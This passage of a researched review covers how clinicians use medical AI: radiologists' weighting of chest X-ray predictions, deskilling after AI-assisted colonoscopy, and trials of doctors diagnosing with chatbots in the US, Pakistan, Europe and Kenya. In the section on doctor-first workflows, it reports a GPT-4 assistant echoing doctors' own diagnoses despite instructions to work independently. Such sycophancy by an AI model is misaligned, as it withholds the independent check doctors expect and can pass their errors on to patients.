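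The researchers also grouped the readings by how double counting should affect them. In 22% of readings, it should push the radiologist the wrong way, and the error rose by 0.042 when the AI's prediction was visible. In 25%, the radiologist should still move the right way and not too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the other 52%, the radiologist should move the right way but may overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by group size, these changes add up to close to the overall increase of 0.003. An ideal reasoner would have improved in all three groups.

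The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each probability a radiologist stated with the rate at which the panel found the condition when that radiologist gave that number. The model with double counting still fitted best, but the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, so the underweighting nearly vanished. Part of the apparent underweighting may therefore come from how radiologists use a probability scale. They registered the main experiment in advance, but not this modelling.

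### Which cases should go to whom

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, showing those predictions on every case is a poor approach. To find a better one, Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI at each level of the AI's prediction, and chose the option with the lowest total cost. That total was the cost of wrong decisions plus $10 for a radiologist's time. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own follow-up recommendations.

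For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of them they should not see the AI's prediction.

Giving a radiologist the AI's prediction is rarely the best way to read an X-ray. The prediction helps radiologists most when it is close to zero, but on those X-rays the AI alone does better still and takes none of their time. When the prediction is in the middle of its range, a radiologist beats the AI but does better without seeing the prediction. The best division of X-rays among the AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI led to fewer serious errors than unaided radiologists made and saved $4.90 of their time per case.

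The result depends on how these radiologists used the AI, and would be very different if they used it well. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with the predictions than without them. With such reasoners, the best allocation would send 21% of cases to the AI alone, to save time, and the rest to a person with AI, even if a missed finding is priced at $10,000. Training people to avoid double counting could therefore be worth more than withholding the AI's predictions, but the experiment did not test such training.

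The calculation also treats one finding at a time. A real report covers everything on the image, so a radiologist who still has to look for a broken rib saves little time if the AI has dealt with the lungs. Radiologists who know that the easy cases have gone to the AI may also read the remaining ones differently.

The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019. It reads images reduced to 320 by 320 pixels and gave the radiologists only probabilities, with no marks on the X-ray. A more accurate classifier would probably handle more cases alone. If it could also read the clinical history, the radiologists would lose part of their advantage. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI, which can write a report or answer questions about a scan.

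The patients had also left hospital long before, so no decision in the experiment affected anyone. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, since the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who first read the X-rays, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The short exposure to the AI may matter more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, which tracked the daily use of software that detects lung clots, found that radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when the software was right or started checking less carefully, and the data cannot distinguish the two. Either way, a weight of 0.26 measured over a few sessions may not last.

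### Separate roles and the objections to them

Rajpurkar, who has joined Topol in arguing for separating the roles of AI and radiologists, co-authored the study. He also co-founded a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use such software.

The experiment supports only one of the arrangements that he and Topol propose, the allocation of whole cases. It did not test an AI that gathers the patient's history before the reading or drafts the report afterwards. Even their allocation model leaves some cases to a person and an AI together, and they expect the arrangements to overlap in practice. A trauma centre, for example, might let AI read chest X-rays first overnight but have doctors read them first when teaching trainees. According to the radiologists' society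 RSNA, they want hospitals to run pilots and publish the results, and suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use.

Rajpurkar has since proposed a more specific rule, which *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they were unsure. Showing clinicians those predictions is hard to reconcile with the experiment, because the remaining cases would be those with middling predictions, the kind that made radiologists worse.

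In interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, 15 of 18 radiologists stressed that they wanted to keep control of the diagnosis. Several warned that AI results sent straight to doctors or patients could cause needless anxiety and follow-up. Half were willing to take full responsibility for errors made with AI, four thought developers should be accountable, and four were unsure. If an AI cleared an X-ray that no radiologist looked at, those who accept responsibility would be answerable for an image they had never seen. The Swedish screening trial avoided this problem because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

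Another objection is that removing the person also removes a useful check. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared software with radiologists on brain scans of emergency patients with suspected bleeding. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the software missed 45, but each found all the bleeds the other missed. The study concludes that the software should act as a second opinion and that specialists should check its positive results.

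That would create a lot of extra work, because the software raised false alarms on 12.65% of scans without bleeding, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. The lack of overlap between the bleeds each missed also needs an independent check of the scans both cleared, because a bleed that both missed would not have been counted. The software's 45 missed bleeds show the risk of letting an AI clear scans alone. An allocation rule would send only scans with doubtful predictions to a radiologist, so a radiologist would see these bleeds only if the software had been unsure about them.

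AI assistance has also helped with prostate scans. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review that supports collaboration as long as a radiologist has final supervision, describes a study in which 61 readers examined 360 scans. With AI, they found 96.8% of significant cancers instead of 94.3%, and correctly cleared 50.1% of the other patients instead of 46.7%. Readers in the chest X-ray experiment did not improve on both measures.

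The same review contains some of the best evidence for separation. In a mammography study, trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI wrongly suggested downgrading a correct finding, experienced radiologists were as likely to be misled as trainees. The chest X-ray readers gave the AI too little weight, while the mammogram readers followed it too readily, so a hospital cannot assume that its staff will err in one particular direction. In a later case, doctors followed wrong advice from chatbots, which shows how far over-reliance can go.

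The review accepts that well-structured separate roles may let people and AI compensate for each other's mistakes, which narrows the disagreement. It describes one arrangement that keeps the readings apart without letting the AI decide alone. In a prospective study of breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram first. If they agreed to clear the woman but the AI flagged the image, an arbitrator reviewed it. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with few extra recalls. The radiologists could not count the AI's evidence twice because they had already made their decisions. But this arrangement adds work, and the arbitrator still has to decide how much weight to give the AI's flag.

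### Differences between radiologists

Radiologists did not improve on average with the AI, but 48% of them improved on the two main findings. The weights *b* and *d* also varied from person to person. The variation can be even larger in daily use. In the lung-clot study, some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and these differences persisted after years of use. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to reject a positive finding, but experience was not clearly related to how often radiologists disagreed with the software.

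*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hospitals could identify in advance which radiologists would benefit from AI, using 140 of the radiologists in the experiment and 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points. None of the following predicted who gained: years of experience, specialising in chest radiology or earlier use of AI tools.

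Yu and colleagues did not find clear evidence that weaker radiologists gain more from AI. When they used the same readings to measure both skill and improvement, poor unaided reading was strongly linked to improvement. But a radiologist who happens to read some cases badly without the AI will probably do better on them the next time, whether or not the AI helps, and this method counts that rebound as a benefit. When they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the link was no longer statistically significant. The AI's own accuracy did matter, since radiologists did worse when its predictions were further from the truth.

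Martin found a pattern by adding a second trait, calibration, measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. Better calibrated radiologists gained more from the AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others who were similarly calibrated. The calibration result makes sense because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to take advice.

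The differences are modest and fragile. Calibration one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra gain of 0.5 percentage points in accuracy, and unaided accuracy one standard deviation lower with an extra gain of 0.7. When Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, the calibration result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in a subsample of 140 radiologists neither result was significant. Martin also co-authored the earlier experiment that first reported this pattern, in which members of the public judged people's ages from photographs.

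## Colonoscopy with AI, and detection rates when the AI is switched off

The chest X-ray experiment measured how radiologists used an AI's predictions over a few sessions, but did not test how months of regular use affect their existing skill. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this effect because hospitals routinely record how often doctors find something, with or without AI.

### What the AI marks and what the detection rate counts

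In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents some cancers. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the bowel wall. The software assists the doctor, who decides whether each marked spot is a real growth and whether to remove it.

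*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. AI software can help only with those that appear on the screen.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, regardless of how many there are or how large they are. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality.

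In randomised trials, detection rates are higher with AI. A meta-analysis of 44 trials, reported by Inside Precision Medicine, found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial called ACCEPT. The equipment then switched the AI on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

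| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was the first to suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors worse at a task that matters to patients, and it attracted a lot of attention.

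The fall in detection varied by centre and endoscopist. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate, and from 29.4% to 21.0% at another. The rates at the other two fell by less than four percentage points each. Without the centre with the highest starting rate, the overall fall was from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is not statistically significant. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

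Budzyń and colleagues concede that regression to the mean, which can also make weak radiologists seem to gain from AI, may explain the large falls in detection at the best centres. It can explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had unusually high detection rates in the autumn.

### Lost skill, less attention or different patients

The study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so some other change that winter could have caused the drop in detection rates.

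The patients examined later were slightly younger, which makes an adenoma less likely, and more of them were men, which makes one more likely. Adjusting for age, sex and alarming symptoms such as bleeding hardly changed the result, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences in why patients were examined.

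The workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that this increase alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer adenomas. However, the count leaves out the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so total workload probably rose by less. The suspension may have affected the detection rate more by changing who was examined, since people from a waiting list could have had fewer adenomas.

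The detection rate with AI makes it harder to blame the decline on lost skill alone. AI is supposed to raise detection, yet the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate of 28.4% a few months earlier. Different patients or worse working conditions would have lowered detection both with and without AI. But so would doctors searching less carefully in every examination, if the software made up for only part of the loss. The data cannot separate these explanations, and the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could itself be due to chance.

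Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Osmani suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when software was marking polyps, but it measured behaviour with the AI on, so it is only indirect evidence about behaviour with the AI off.

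van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can count on the software to spot polyps may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction matters in practice, because a doctor who has merely stopped concentrating should recover quickly once the AI is gone.

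### Why earlier trials may overstate the benefit

If regular use of AI does lower unaided detection, the randomised trials may overstate its benefit. The same doctors often do colonoscopies both with and without AI over the same months of a trial, and the unaided examinations stand in for ordinary care. If the doctors have become worse without AI, the unaided rate falls and the AI looks better, even though patients have not benefited more.

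In the Polish data, the apparent effect of AI depends on the comparison. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies in the same months, which is the comparison a trial makes, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced. The pooled trials found a gain of 8 points, so if detection in their unaided groups had also fallen by 6 points, that would account for three-quarters of the gain. That is an extreme assumption, since doctors who first use the software when a trial starts may have had little time to come to depend on it. Exposure to AI could also have lowered unaided detection in the Swedish breast screening trial, because the same sixteen radiologists read the images of both groups.

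Several non-randomised studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from AI in colonoscopy, which is consistent with inflated trial results. Mansour, in *Jury is still out on CADe*, points out that doctors in trials know whether the AI is on, which may bias the results. Another possible explanation is that doctors in ordinary practice may not use the AI. In a study described by Orzeszko and colleagues, endoscopists could choose whether to switch the software on. They did so in 52.1% of cases, and detection did not improve.

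### Skill after years of use, and after the AI is removed

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room, alternating between aided and unaided work as the Polish doctors did. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then plotted learning curves, using a running total that tracks whether a doctor's detection is improving or declining.

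Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the AI arrived kept improving in examinations without it, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the study as the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. It attributed the Polish decline mainly to less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 doctors in Poland were veterans.

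The Japanese study also has weaknesses. Its research team included developers of detection software. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill from relying on AI.

In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists perform 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

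| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate while they had it. Once it was removed, their rate was about the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate did not improve with the AI or fall significantly when it was removed. Individual results improved for some doctors and worsened for others, with six of the 13 doing worse at the end than at the start.

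Pedersen and colleagues think their result is compatible with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any decline may be temporary. This fits lapsed attention better than lost skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, or a rise to about 31%, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The test is weaker for the inexperienced group, who were still learning and would probably have improved anyway. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The trial also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in spotting tiny ones.

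A review published in October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

### More adenomas, and whether fewer cancers follow

All of this assumes that the detection rate matters to patients. The evidence that it does comes from before AI, when a high rate was a sign that a doctor had inspected the bowel thoroughly. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that AI may break this link. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, without the doctor inspecting any more of the bowel. A hospital's rate could then rise while its patients' risk of cancer stayed the same.

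The pooled trials give some support to this worry. According to HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024), colonoscopies with AI found more adenomas but similar numbers of advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, also reports a drawback of AI, a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless.

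The same doubt applies to the Polish decline. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards when it was switched off. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but there is no sign in them that the doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

Henry and East also suggest that AI can do harm by drawing attention to trivial growths. In the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across. The software mainly helps with small, subtle growths, so the team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are more likely to explain the gap.

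Some of the percentages in this exchange are misleading. The reply reports high-grade adenomas, those closest to becoming cancer, as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, a significant difference. But the counts are 79 and 72, which do not match those percentages in two groups of 2,356 patients. They fit if the percentages are shares of all the growths found. Doctors find many more small growths with AI, so the high-grade share shrinks even if they find as many high-grade ones. Per patient, the groups hardly differ in high-grade adenomas. The gap in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about three times in a hundred.

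Okumura's team agrees with Henry and East that nobody knows whether AI-supported detection prevents later cancers. The ACCEPT trial, in which the Polish centres took part, may eventually show whether AI support reduces cancer cases and deaths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

### Learners and other professions

Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, looking at the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each did after training. The detection rate was 35.5% for those trained with AI and 30.3% for the others. This result goes against the concern that AI might harm trainees more than veterans, since trainees may never acquire the skill. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look closely.

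The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates ranging from 14% to 36% among trainees, so three slightly better doctors in one group could account for the whole gap.

Outside medicine, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers who used AI learnt less from the task, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

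A 2018 study of accountants, which Lenharo also describes, provides a better example of lost skill. The accountants had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than ten years. When their firm no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Other doctors who wrote to the journal want similar sessions for trainees. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established remedy yet. If AI does prevent cancers, switching it off for practice would deprive some patients of that benefit, unless the practice took place in simulation.

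## Doctors diagnosing cases with a chatbot

The software in the mammography, X-ray and colonoscopy studies looks for particular findings in an image. A chatbot built on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text how to write replies, can consider a patient's whole case, suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it. Most trials of doctors working with chatbots have used written cases, but two studies in Kenya have tested a chatbot with real patients.

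### The 2024 trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that later studies have tried to improve on. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT service. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

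For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, then named the most likely one and up to three next steps, such as tests. Two other doctors scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each one | 12 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
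| Next steps | 2 |

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

Only two of the 19 points behind the 92% depend on the final diagnosis, while 12 reward a full account of the evidence, so the figure is not the share of cases in which GPT-4 named the right disease. GPT-4 may have an advantage under this scoring because it writes a complete answer in seconds, while a doctor has about ten minutes per case and has to type. The figure also comes from only three runs through the six cases. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30.

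### Why the doctors did not gain

Goh and colleagues think the doctors may have worded their questions poorly, since a language model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the request. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, but the doctors got no training, and nine of the 25 with access had used such a model at most once before. The researchers suggest training doctors or building ready-made instructions into hospital software. They also suggest changing how the chatbot interacts with doctors, for instance by having it point out findings that don't fit a diagnosis.

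Every doctor whose chat record is available had consulted GPT-4, so lack of use does not explain the result. The doctors may have read good advice and kept their own answers, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment often did. The trial cannot confirm this because the doctors did not record their answers before consulting the chatbot.

### Treatment decisions

Much the same team found a gain from GPT-4 when they moved from diagnosis to treatment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors up to five cases in which the right next step depends on the patient's circumstances. For example, a two-centimetre lump in the lung may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeated scans if the patient has a short time to live. Doctors received information in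 stages and could not change earlier answers.

Panels of five experts wrote the marking schemes, which gave credit for any reasonable answer. Few people would think of every such answer, so scores were low, and a score of 40% is not a fail. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a gain of 6.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so doctors using it did about as well as the model but no better.

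Part of this gain may reflect fuller answers rather than better decisions. The marking scheme did not penalise wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. One reviewer rated every response and judged that 7.7% of those written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could lead to severe harm.

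The treatment trial's result is consistent with the diagnosis trial's. Its gain of 6.5 points lies inside the diagnosis trial's confidence interval, so GPT-4 may have helped in both, with the diagnosis trial too small to detect it.

### Doctors trained to use the model

A trial in Pakistan tested doctors trained to use a chatbot. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 doctors who finished the trial, those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with conventional resources 42.6%, a far larger gap than in the American trials. The model was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. According to LUMS, lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's university in Lahore, all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

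All the doctors took the course before the researchers divided them into groups, so the trial shows how much the model helps trained doctors, not whether training produced the gain. Testing that would require a group that had the model but not the course. The unaided doctors scored much lower than the 74% in the American diagnosis trial, which left more room for improvement, although different graders may account for some of the gap.

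Even after training, the doctors using the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, though they beat it in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. But the doctors lost more points by departing from the model in other cases than they gained in these.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

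*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and to criticise both. The trial randomly assigned 70 American doctors to one of two workflows and used the same six cases and 19-point scheme as the 2024 trial.

| Step | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
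| 1 | The doctor pastes the case into the chatbot. | The doctor studies the case without AI and writes a full set of answers. |
| 2 | The AI gives five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. | The doctor pastes the case and the answers into the chatbot. |
| 3 | The doctor reads these and drafts answers. | The AI analyses the case, under instructions not to consider the doctor's answers yet. |
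| 4 | If the doctor wishes, the AI compares the two sets of answers. | The AI shows where the two agree and differ, and comments on each diagnosis. |
| 5 | The doctor can question the AI, then submits final answers. | The doctor can question the AI, then keeps or revises the first answers. |

Only the doctor-first workflow makes the doctor form an independent judgement. In the other one, the doctor has already read the AI's list.

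Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 90%. Both workflows improved on doctors without AI, but neither showed synergy, since neither outscored the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the workflows could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors scored about 9 points higher when the AI went first, a statistically significant difference.

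After doctors in the doctor-first workflow saw the AI's advice, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12. So the AI made some doctors' decisions worse, a danger that other researchers have measured by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than intended. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's initial analysis with the doctors' first answers in a sample of 58 sessions. The AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not been given the doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had, despite instructions to work independently. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, and an AI that repeats a doctor's diagnoses cannot correct the doctor's errors. Software could avoid this by sending the model the case alone and passing on the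 doctor's answers only after the model has finished its analysis.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tailored chatbot, because unaided doctors and the AI alone scored about the same as in the 2024 trial. But no group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot. The doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial by Everett and colleagues' count. The unaided score of 75% came from the first answers of the doctor-first group, so some of that group's gain may come from looking at the case a second time.

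### A certified tool in rheumatology

Prof. Valmed is a language model that has been cleared as a medical product in Europe since March 2025. It is "retrieval augmented", meaning that it looks up documents before it answers. Veeva's *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, a copy of a trial registration, explains that it was worth testing in rheumatology because patients with rheumatic diseases often wait a long time for a diagnosis.

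MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial in which researchers led by Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases with or without the chatbot. One patient was a 61-year-old man with ringing ears, worsening hearing, joint pain and red eyes, who had a rare inflammatory disease called Cogan syndrome. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses and stated how confident they were in each.

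| | Doctors with Prof. Valmed | Doctors without it | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |

The tool more than halved the time per case but made no significant difference to accuracy. Doctors using it were right exactly as often as the tool alone, which would happen if many of them adopted its answer. The researchers did find substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance.

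The tool also made the doctors more overconfident. Before they consulted it, they were on average 39% confident in their diagnoses and right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. The test was very small, covering only three rare diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. But a doctor who is faster and more confident has less reason to recheck a wrong diagnosis.

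An earlier trial from the same group, with medical students, had a better result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone, a rare case of synergy. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case against 287 for the other students. They may have used the model to think a case through, whereas the doctors used Prof. Valmed to finish sooner, but neither trial tested this explanation.

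### How well AI does alone

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now well behind the best systems. The current benchmark for AI alone is a study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026 and describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while general physicians using reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

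MAI-DxO and the doctors had to ask questions and order tests instead of reading a prepared summary. This is closer to real practice than the written cases above. But every simulated case has a known diagnosis to find, whereas many people at a clinic have only a minor illness. Real patients also forget things, need a physical examination, may be unable to afford a test, and live with the results of treatment.

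The Microsoft figures compare AI with doctors who did not have it, so they do not show what the two would achieve together, but they do show how little room is left for synergy. If the doctor's and the AI's errors were unrelated, a doctor who saw the AI's answer would have to choose correctly in about 90% of the cases where exactly one of them was right to beat the AI on the hard cases. The threshold would be about 82% on the emergency cases, compared with 60% in the earlier example of a doctor who scores 80 and an AI that scores 85.

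### A chatbot in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs busy clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. In January 2025 Penda gave half of its clinical officers a new version of a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check their work. Each time a clinical officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software automatically sends the notes so far to the model, which returns one of three signals. Green means no concern. Yellow is a warning the clinical officer can choose to open. Red is a pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing, although they can still reject its advice.

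This workflow resembles the doctor-first one, except that the AI interrupts only when it finds a problem. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She says that without the tool she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Two studies measured the tool's effects. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff took part in the analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients, which ran between April and July. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis,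 though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice.

### Errors in the notes

In Korom and colleagues' study, 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinical officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The study's figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so these rates are rough.

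Agweyu and colleagues also found an improvement. They asked a panel of six Kenyan family doctors to review 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

Better notes are the clearest gain to have carried over from written cases to clinics, but they are not quite the same as better care. The model flags information missing from the notes, so a clinical officer can clear the flag by writing more, and the reviewers then judge the fuller record. In Korom and colleagues' study, the largest improvement was a 32% fall in errors in recording the patient's history and examination. The title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), therefore goes a little beyond the evidence. Staff at the British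 research centre worked on the randomised trial.

### Treatment and patients' health

Agweyu and colleagues also checked specific decisions, and here the gain mostly disappears.

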